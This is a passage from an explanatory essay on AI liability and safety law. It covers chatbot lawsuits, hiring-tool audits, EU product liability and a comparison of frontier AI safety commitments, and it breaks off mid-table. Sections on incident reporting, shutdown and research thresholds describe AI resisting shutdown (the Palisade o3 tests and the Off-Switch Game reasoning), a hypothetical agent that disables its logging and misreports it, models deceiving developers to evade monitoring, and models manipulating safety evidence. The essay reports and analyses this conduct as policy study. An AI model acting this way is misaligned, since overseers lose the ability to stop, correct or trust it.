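Product liability needed more adapting, because courts developed it for physical things. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and she alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. She argued for strict liability as well as negligence.

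Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that courts had traditionally hesitated to call software a product. They have been even less willing to apply product liability to words and ideas. In May 2025 the federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the app's design choices, such as the failure to check users' ages or the decision to give characters human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. Conway also refused, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. She let Garcia's claim against Google continue on the theory that Google had supplied a component.

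The legal scholar Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks this line between design and ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is strong for human mannerisms, which in a text chatbot consist of words, but weaker for the missing age check, which a company could add without changing any conversation. Goldman replies that the Constitution forbids the government from requiring age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

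Goldman also worries that a company that lets others build on its model could become liable for whatever they make, and might stop sharing the model. Another critic, the law professor John McGinnis, shares Balkin's worry that strict liability may discourage innovation, especially when a system's benefits are hard for a court to see. That worry applies to vaccines as much as to chatbots, and for many vaccines the United States addresses it by compensating injured people from a fund.

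No higher court will rule on these questions in Garcia's case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in January to settle and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also settled. Conway's ruling can persuade other judges but does not bind them. No jury has decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

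### Governments and charities as plaintiffs

States can sue AI companies without waiting for a bereaved parent to do so. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the main allegations are that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion, and misled the public about its safety. The chatbot allegedly reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

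The states rely mainly on laws against misleading consumers. One advantage of these laws is that a state can often win penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that the claim caused a particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the same approach had already won $942 million from Meta. Florida's suit of June 2026 adds claims of negligence and product liability, and also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.

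Some of the eight states' demands stretch consumer law a long way. Besides changes to ChatGPT, the states want limits on AI models that improve themselves, unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values. A court can order a company to stop running a false advertisement, but it is much less clear why a false claim about a chatbot's safety would entitle a judge to supervise research on its successors. None of these cases has reached trial.

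On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their main aim is to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

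This case will test whether general law can prevent a catastrophe as well as compensate for smaller harms. California's law is broad and lets judges order a business to stop a practice. But since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the staff time an association spends responding to a practice can count as such a loss, so the groups can argue that they meet this condition.

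If they get past that point, the judge would have to decide which models are too advanced, what evidence of safety would be enough, and who should check it. Legislators normally give such decisions to an agency with technical staff. The companies' own warnings are good evidence that the risk deserves attention, but a judge could not use them to decide where the limit should be.

### New York's audits

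New York City wrote Local Law 144 for automated hiring tools and has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. For example, if the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although general discrimination law still applies.

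For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision and lets each employer judge whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring its duties. The researchers called this "null compliance".

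New York City officials did little to check whether employers were complying. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's auditors found that complaints went to the wrong place and that officials checked published audits only superficially. Officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of unlawful use counted separately, but they deter few employers if the city is unlikely to impose them.

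Even a proper audit can miss discrimination. Sellers mentions research from Stanford University that found that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall results while systematically screening out some groups. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two kinds of job:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black pass rate divided by white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 |
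| Warehouse jobs | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.25 |
| All jobs | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, Black and white applicants appear to be treated equally, but a Black applicant for an office job has half the chance of a white one. Combined results could also hide such a gap in human recruiters' decisions, so the remedy, a separate audit for each kind of job, need not be specific to AI.

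The law would have helped Mobley by requiring a notice that a tool was assessing his application. Workday now argues that most of the 15,000 applicants cannot prove a tool assessed theirs. But the audits the law requires cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would have revealed nothing about age or disability.

### Laws that have not yet been tried

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination in 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses that used these systems also had to assess their effects. The law was due to apply from February 2026, but legislators delayed it to the end of June, then replaced it in May before it took effect.

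The original Act therefore never applied to anyone. Its replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027 and drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It mostly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results, and let them correct their data and request a human review of the decision. This will be easier to comply with, but it leaves more of the work to the people the system turned down. Nobody can yet compare the two versions by their results.

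Connecticut chose a narrower rule. Since 1 October 2026, employers there have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they used an automated tool. The reason for the rule isn't specific to AI, since Lin and Rivers had already reached similar conclusions from general law, and an employer could hardly escape liability by blaming a recruitment agency either. But the rule spares the next applicant a long argument about the point, which helps when a case like Mobley's can take years to get past preliminary questions. According to Mills, employers will also have to tell people about such tools from October 2027.

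The EU's AI Act goes much further than either state. Its high-risk tier covers listed uses in areas such as education, recruitment, credit, public benefits, policing and migration, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Before selling such a system, its provider must:

- identify its risks and reduce them;
- check that the training data are suitable and look for bias in them;
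- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
- give users clear instructions and make it possible for a person to oversee the system;
- make it suitably accurate and secure.

Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions and assign a competent person to oversee it. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

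These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because officials had not finished the technical standards that companies would follow to comply. The delay also gives companies longer to release systems that will escape the duties, because systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally exempt until somebody changes their design significantly. Companies may have used the extra time to prepare, but there is no record yet of whether the rules reduce harm.

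### Harms that never reach a court

This does not show that general law deals better with harm, because its successes are easier to see than its failures. Each success is a court case with a named plaintiff and defendant. Moffatt knew about the loss as soon as the airline refused the refund. But a woman whom a screening tool wrongly ranks fortieth gets the same email as every other rejected applicant, so she has no reason to call a lawyer.

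Some harms are spread so thinly that nobody sues over them. If a chatbot made ten million people slightly lonelier, hardly any of them could prove an injury worth a lawsuit. A state attorney general can act for all of them, which is one advantage of the suits against OpenAI, but usually still needs some striking cases to bring to court.

Prevented harm leaves even less evidence. If an employer drops a biased tool after a private audit, there is no lawsuit, and people outside the company may never hear about it. General law can also prevent harm. After families began suing, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chats. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the press and politicians were also pressing the company, and nobody can measure how much harm the ban prevented.

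This makes it hard to judge a preventive law by the cases it produces, but it does not excuse New York's, because an audit that nobody carried out cannot have revealed any bias. The best defence of Local Law 144 is that some employers may have stopped using hiring tools to avoid an audit. Judging the law by the number of published audits would make that look like a failure, though it is not clear that applicants benefited if tired recruiters did the sorting instead.

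### Two European routes to compensation

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two ways to help people injured by AI. One was a law about AI, and the other revised the general 1985 rules on defective products.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim showed that the defendant had broken a duty of care, the court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

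The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. All software counts as a product except free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

| | AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI only | All products, including software |
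| Who might have to pay | Anyone at fault, including a business that used the AI | Mainly the manufacturer, or an importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Must somebody have been careless? | Yes | No |
| Harm | Whatever national law on fault covers, which can include discrimination | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data |
| Help with proof | Disclosure for high-risk systems, and a presumed link between the fault and the output | Disclosure, and a presumed defect or causal link |
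| Status | Withdrawn in 2025 | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

Suppose Inês, who has diabetes and lives in Porto, buys a new insulin pump in February 2027. A machine-learning model in the pump reads her blood sugar and sets each dose. One night in June it gives her seven units of insulin over four hours, though she usually needs about three. Her blood sugar drops, she has a seizure, and she breaks her shoulder. The manufacturer says the sensor must have slipped.

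Inês does not have to show that anyone was careless, but she normally has to prove three things: that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Her shoulder proves the second. The other two depend on information that the manufacturer holds, and the directive helps her get at them in stages:

1. **She makes a plausible case.** Her hospital records and the dose history on her phone are probably enough. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the sensor readings, its test results and complaints from other customers. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets.
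2. **The manufacturer refuses.** The court must then presume that the pump was defective.
3. **The manufacturer complies, but the evidence is unclear.** Suppose neither side's experts can say why the model chose those doses. If the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes a defect. It does the same if the pump obviously malfunctioned.
4. **Neither of those shortcuts applies.** Inês can still win if the technology makes proof excessively difficult for her and she shows that a defect is likely. The complaints might reveal that 11 other customers had low blood sugar at night in the week after the same software update. The court would then presume the defect, and it can presume the causal link on the same basis.
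5. **The manufacturer answers.** It can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with readings that show that the sensor came loose at two in the morning.

Inês doesn't have to explain how the model works. The model's opacity would probably have defeated her claim under many countries' older rules, but here it is a reason to ease her burden of proof. The English presumption in the Post Office cases had the opposite effect.

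The rule does this without being specific to AI. Inês would follow the same steps if the pump's software were a million lines of code that programmers had written by hand, and she could also follow them after an injury from a new drug whose effects scientists did not fully understand. AI will probably make such difficulties more common, but the court only has to decide how hard the proof is, not whether the product contains AI.

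The directive gives no figure for how likely a defect has to be, and courts in different countries may disagree about when proof is excessively difficult. Governments may also let manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A manufacturer might try that defence when a model does something that no test predicted, but the defence doesn't cover defects that were merely hard to find.

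AI-specific rules can also strengthen the general rule. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices, Inês could use the shortcut in the third step if the manufacturer had ignored a relevant duty.

The withdrawal of the other directive leaves a gap that the new product rules do not fill. If a screening tool rejects a woman in Lisbon because of her age, she cannot claim under product liability, which covers injuries such as a broken shoulder but not the loss of a job. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but she may struggle to get those facts. In the *Meister* case of 2012, a software engineer, Galina Meister, suspected that a company had rejected her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to find out whether the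 employer had hired somebody else, although a court could take a refusal to answer into account. Meister's case did not depend on an algorithm, and a right to disclosure in discrimination cases would have helped her as well as the woman in Lisbon.

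## Which AI safety commitments depend on features that only AI has?

Companies and legislators have written dozens of safety commitments for the most capable AI models. Nearly all of these commitments mention only AI, but the reasons for them may also apply to other technologies. Applying the comparison test to twelve of them gives a better idea of how much of AI safety policy depends on features that only AI has.

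### The documents

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records voluntary promises that 16 companies made in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is compulsory.

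Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers do not have to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor under it until 2028.

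Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have safety frameworks, published plans for finding and limiting severe risks from their own models. In September 2026, THE Journal reported that Microsoft had taken a different approach and published a draft code of conduct for its models, which ranks human control above finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

### Twelve commitments compared

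The commitments fall into three groups:

- **General norms.** The reason survives when something else replaces the AI, and the usual methods still work.
- **Adapted norms.** The reason survives, but somebody has to write new methods for AI.
- **Norms with no adequate counterpart.** AI defeats the safeguard that the closest existing rule relies on, so applying the old rules together would still leave a gap.

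| Commitment | Where it appears | Closest counterpart without AI | What the comparison leaves out | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | All three state laws, EU Code, company frameworks | Safety case for an oil platform | Very little | General |
| Report serious incidents | All three state laws, EU Code | Reports from nuclear plants | Little, apart from deception by a model | General |
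| Protect whistleblowers | California and Illinois laws | Protection for nuclear workers | Nothing important | General |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois law | Audit of a company's accounts | Agreed standards for judging a model | General |
| Keep model weights secure | All three state laws, EU Code, company frameworks | Security at a laboratory that holds pathogens | The model itself may be the insider | Adapted |
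| Test for dangerous capabilities | EU Code, company frameworks | Review of risky biology experiments | Developers don't choose which abilities a model gains | Adapted |
| Label AI output | Seoul commitments, AI Act | Labels on retouched photographs | A hidden mark that survives copying | Adapted |
| Leave written reasoning unpenalised | Google's stated practice | Protection for pilots who report their own mistakes | Training can hide evidence without anyone deciding to | Adapted |
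| Consider the model's welfare | Anthropic's promises | Animal welfare law | Agreed signs of suffering | Adapted |
| Make models accept shutdown | Microsoft's draft code | Emergency stop on a machine | A machine does not work around its switch | No adequate counterpart |
| Test for deceptive behaviour | Company frameworks | Emissions tests, vetting of staff | A designer to blame, or a past to check | No adequate counterpart |
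| Set a threshold for AI-accelerated research | Company frameworks | Automatic shutdown of a reactor | A known danger level and independent instruments | No adequate counterpart |

Four of the twelve commitments are general norms, five are adapted, and three have no adequate counterpart. Several of these placements are debatable, and splitting one commitment into two would change the totals.

### Oil platforms, nuclear plants and accountants

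In July 1988, explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Britain then began to require a safety case for each offshore platform. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has reduced the risks far enough. The platform can't operate until the regulator accepts the safety case.

AI developers have borrowed the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that any frontier developer whose models could help novices make biological weapons present "a strong argument" that this will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. As in the North Sea, the reason is that the company knows its system best, so it should have to justify the risk to the people who might suffer from it. Anthropic also thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide whether such arguments are good enough.

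The state laws don't go that far. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "very light-touch" and explains that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A developer must publish and follow its plan, but nobody has to approve it.

Approval would not guarantee a good plan. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

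Incident reporting also transfers easily from other industries to AI. An American nuclear plant has to tell its regulator about an emergency within an hour. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states shorten this to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In both industries, reports let officials respond, and they help other companies avoid the same mistake.

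Whistleblower protection needs even less adaptation to AI. The Assembly committee notes that California already forbade employers to punish workers for reporting a breach of the law. But a practice can be dangerous without being illegal, particularly in an industry with few rules, so SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. American nuclear workers have long had protection when they raise safety concerns, and a legislature could extend that protection to every industry without mentioning AI.

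The California protection is also narrow because it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. A cleaner or a sales engineer who discovers the same danger has to rely on the older general law. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

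The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its audit rule from accounting. It requires annual audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term accountants already use. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

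Accountants have spent decades agreeing how to value a warehouse or a doubtful debt, but no comparable standards exist for deciding whether a developer has tested a model enough. The Illinois law largely avoids this difficulty by having the auditor check whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

The bill's supporters did not claim that these measures were new. The Daily Herald quotes state representative Daniel Didech comparing AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which all brought risks that governments addressed with safeguards. The comparison fits the four general norms well.

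### When a model deceives its developer

One clause in the state laws fits that comparison less well. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
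4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law use the same four categories in almost the same words.

These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or acting without meaningful human supervision. In the last case, the model must carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft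 "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Here legislators used something like LawAI's fictive approach, which describes an agent's conduct by asking what crime a person would have committed.

The fourth category is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. The agent turns off the program that logs its actions because logging slows its work, then reports that the program is still running. Nothing else goes wrong. If this happened on a spare computer for ten minutes, the developer could reasonably decide that it did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That decision would be harder to justify if the same agent helped train the company's next model.

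The exception for tests is sensible, because developers who had to report every lie that a test provoked would have a reason to run fewer tests. But the exception covers only tests designed to bring out deception. If a model misled its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the developer might still have to report it.

This clause brings a model's own conduct into a statute, but the reason for it is older than AI. American banks must report suspected crimes by their own employees, however small the sum, because a dishonest insider can defeat the controls that protect everyone else. The clause does not require proof that the model intended to deceive. It extends a familiar duty to a new kind of insider, so incident reporting as a whole still belongs with the general norms.

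The other three categories are narrow. Under SB 53, the theft of a model that could help build a weapon would not count as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. The Assembly committee lists this harm requirement, which applies to some kinds of incident, among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. Under the EU Code, which is stricter, companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model has taken its own weights.

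### Familiar aims that need new methods

A laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens controls who enters, vets its staff and keeps records of its samples. An AI developer has the same reason to protect its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, just as someone could steal a few cells from a culture and leave the rest.

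Protecting an AI model takes different methods from protecting a laboratory's virus samples, because a model can be stolen over a network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes. If the computers that hold it can send out only ten megabytes a second, a thief needs about 56 hours to copy it, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. It also plans to log all its critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. Unlike a virus, an AI system could help a thief steal it.

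Labels on AI output have a closer precedent in France, which since 2017 has required a notice on advertisements that digitally make a model's body look thinner or larger. The notice is meant to keep viewers from mistaking an altered picture for a faithful one, and the same reason applies to labels on AI images. But anyone can crop out a printed notice, so AI developers also use watermarks, hidden patterns that a computer can detect.

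One method for text works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, favoured and unfavoured.
2. The program makes the favoured words slightly more likely.
3. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. In 200 ordinary words it expects about 100, with a typical variation (standard deviation) of about seven.
4. If it finds 130, the excess is more than four times the typical variation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

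Rewriting a watermarked passage can remove much of the pattern, and watermarks can't identify fakes made without AI. The rule against deceiving people is general, but watermarking as a way to enforce it works only because a program chooses each word by probability.

Google does not penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, for the same reason that the aviation regulator protects pilots who report their own mistakes. Punishment would lead to the evidence being withheld. But while a pilot has to decide not to report a mistake, training can lead a model to leave such evidence out of its reasoning without anyone deciding that it should.

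Model welfare sounds like the most unusual commitment on the list. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. That November it promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Anthropic thinks the possibility that its models can suffer justifies some inexpensive precautions, though it does not claim to know that they can.

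An octopus can take the model's place in this argument without any loss. In 2022 Britain extended its law on animal sentience to octopuses and crabs, after a review of the scientific evidence found that they probably have feelings. If a creature may be able to suffer, people have a reason to take care, whatever the creature is made of. **The reason for considering a model's welfare is therefore a general one.**

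The evidence is different for AI. Scientists looked at the octopus's nervous system and at whether it tended its wounds. A language model has no wounds to tend, and it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them, so its complaints are weak evidence. It is also unclear whether the thing that might suffer is the weights, a running copy or a single conversation. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious at all. Developers would find that rule easier to follow, but it would not help a system that suffered without seeming to.

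### Dangerous abilities in models and in viruses

In 2011 two teams of scientists altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that publishing the work would show others how to start one. In 2012 the US government adopted a policy on "dual-use" research, meaning research that could be used for good or harm. The policy listed 15 pathogens and toxins and required officials to review seven kinds of federally funded experiment involving them, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit.

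The case for testing models before release rests on the same principle, that people should find out whether their work would help a mass murderer before they release it. AI is easier to check in some ways. Scientists could not be sure the altered flu would spread until they had made it, but a developer can test a model's knowledge with questions about harmless microbes.

The biologists' rules would not work for a model, because no list of forbidden experiments can cover an ability that arises as a by-product of ordinary training. A reviewer can read a proposal to alter bird flu and guess what might result, and a laboratory that never works with flu will not accidentally create a pandemic strain of it. But training a model to help chemistry students and fix code may also make it better at planning a poisoning.

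Developers also have to measure how much help the model adds to what people could do anyway. Suppose 200 science graduates try to plan the production of a harmless microbe that is about as hard to grow as a dangerous one. Half of them use only the internet and the other half also use the model:

| | People | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 100 | 8 |
| Internet and model | 100 | 20 |

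The model adds 12 percentage points to the success rate, making success two and a half times as likely. The design comes from drug trials, but the result is harder to use than a drug trial's. The graduates may not know how to use the model well, so a small difference does not prove that it is safe. A large difference might disappear in a real laboratory, where a workable plan still has to be carried out.

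The laws and frameworks do not all use the same baseline for this comparison. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. Anthropic sets two thresholds, the first for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. The second concerns new kinds of weapon, and a model meets it if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline for the second threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model might look harmless merely because the previous one was nearly as dangerous.

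Like AI models, universities give people dangerous knowledge, yet nobody tests how much a university's virology course would help a terrorist. A university knows its students, teaches only a few hundred at a time, and can hope that most have a conscience, whereas a model teaches the same material to millions of strangers. Capability tests serve the old purpose of preventing the misuse of dangerous knowledge, but AI developers have to invent most of the tests themselves.

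### Shutdown and the emergency stop

EU law requires most industrial machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. A worker who sees a sleeve caught in the rollers must be able to stop the machine without asking anyone. Microsoft's draft code appears to apply the same idea when it requires models to accept shutdown.

But the draft's rule about accepting shutdown covers what the system itself will do when someone tries to turn it off, which the machinery rule leaves out. An emergency stop, like the guard on a saw, works because the machine doesn't look for a way around it.

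A developer's ability to cut the power to its servers is a strong reason not to worry about this with a chatbot that only answers questions. It is a weaker reason with an agent that works on customers' computers, or whose job includes looking after the servers. Somebody also has to know that the system needs stopping, and an agent that has hidden its mistakes may give nobody a reason to stop it.

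The problem arises from the pursuit of almost any goal, without any fear of death. A paper called *The Off-Switch Game*, by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows why with a simple model. Suppose a system is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of costing the user 10. It has three options:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
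- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for a person who can tell good actions from bad ones and will stop only the bad ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the person has information that the system lacks. But suppose the system is certain that the action is worth 10, and expects the person to stop it by mistake one time in five. Then acting is worth 10 and waiting only 8, so the system does better by its own measure if it bypasses the switch. An overconfident system has a reason to resist being switched off, even if its only goal is to benefit its user.

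In 2025 Palisade Research tested this by giving real models a series of arithmetic problems and warning them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the model had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be stopped. When they told it that shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared.

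That reply is reassuring about the model's motives, but the comparison with a machine still fails, because an emergency stop works without a carefully worded instruction.

An employee is a better comparison. Many American workplaces follow a rule called "obey now, grieve later", which means a worker who thinks an order is unfair has to follow it and complain afterwards, unless the order is illegal or dangerous. Similarly, a suspended police officer hands in her gun before a hearing decides whether she did anything wrong. An organisation needs to be able to stop someone before it has settled who is right, and that reason applies equally to AI.

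But the rule for employees works partly because they fear dismissal and because a guard can escort a person out of the building. Fear of dismissal does not deter a model, and an agent may be running in many places at once. Since neither the machine's safeguard nor the employee's works on an AI agent, developers have to train the agent to accept being stopped and then check that it does. This is a norm about how to build an agent's motives, which machine makers and employers have not needed.

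For similar reasons, tests for deceptive behaviour have no adequate counterpart outside AI. If training produces the deception, investigators cannot trace it to a person who designed it, as they could with Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and a new model has no track record to check.

Lawmakers have been cautious about regulating shutdown. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law dropped this requirement, but it makes large developers explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight.

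### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is met if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

The second way has a numerical test. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise see, or two years' progress in one, and it must be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, a developer's computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, which multiplies the effective scale of its models by 3 × 3 = 9. The threshold is then two years' growth in a single year, or roughly 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling each researcher's output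 would not necessarily achieve this, because experiments would still need computing power.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces this change through the company's share-sale filings. In an earlier version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models.

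The day before, the company had said in a safety document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled also makes the announcement plausible.

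Counting expectations makes sense for an early warning, because a doubling has been under way for several months before anyone can measure it. But outsiders cannot easily check what a company expects.

The closest parallel to this threshold outside AI is in nuclear reactors. Operators measure how quickly the chain reaction is growing, and many reactors shut down automatically if it grows too fast. The reactor limit and the AI threshold both exist because a process that feeds on itself can speed up faster than the people in charge can respond. But physicists know which growth rates are dangerous, and all reactor operators work from the same physics, while AI companies have chosen different numbers. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, reserved its highest level for models that could deliver a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that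 pace for several months.

Anthropic warns that by the time AI does much of the company's research, it may also do much of the analysis behind the company's safety claims, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A nuclear reactor's instruments are independent of its fuel, and the fuel has no part in the safety analysis. This difference is the best reason for putting the threshold among the norms with no adequate counterpart.

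Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its own AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that would keep out the most capable governments and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. It says it can't commit to those measures on its own.

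### Which commitments are binding?

So far, legislators have mostly turned the familiar commitments into law:

| Group | Required by law, now or by 2028 | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| General norms | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, audits | None |
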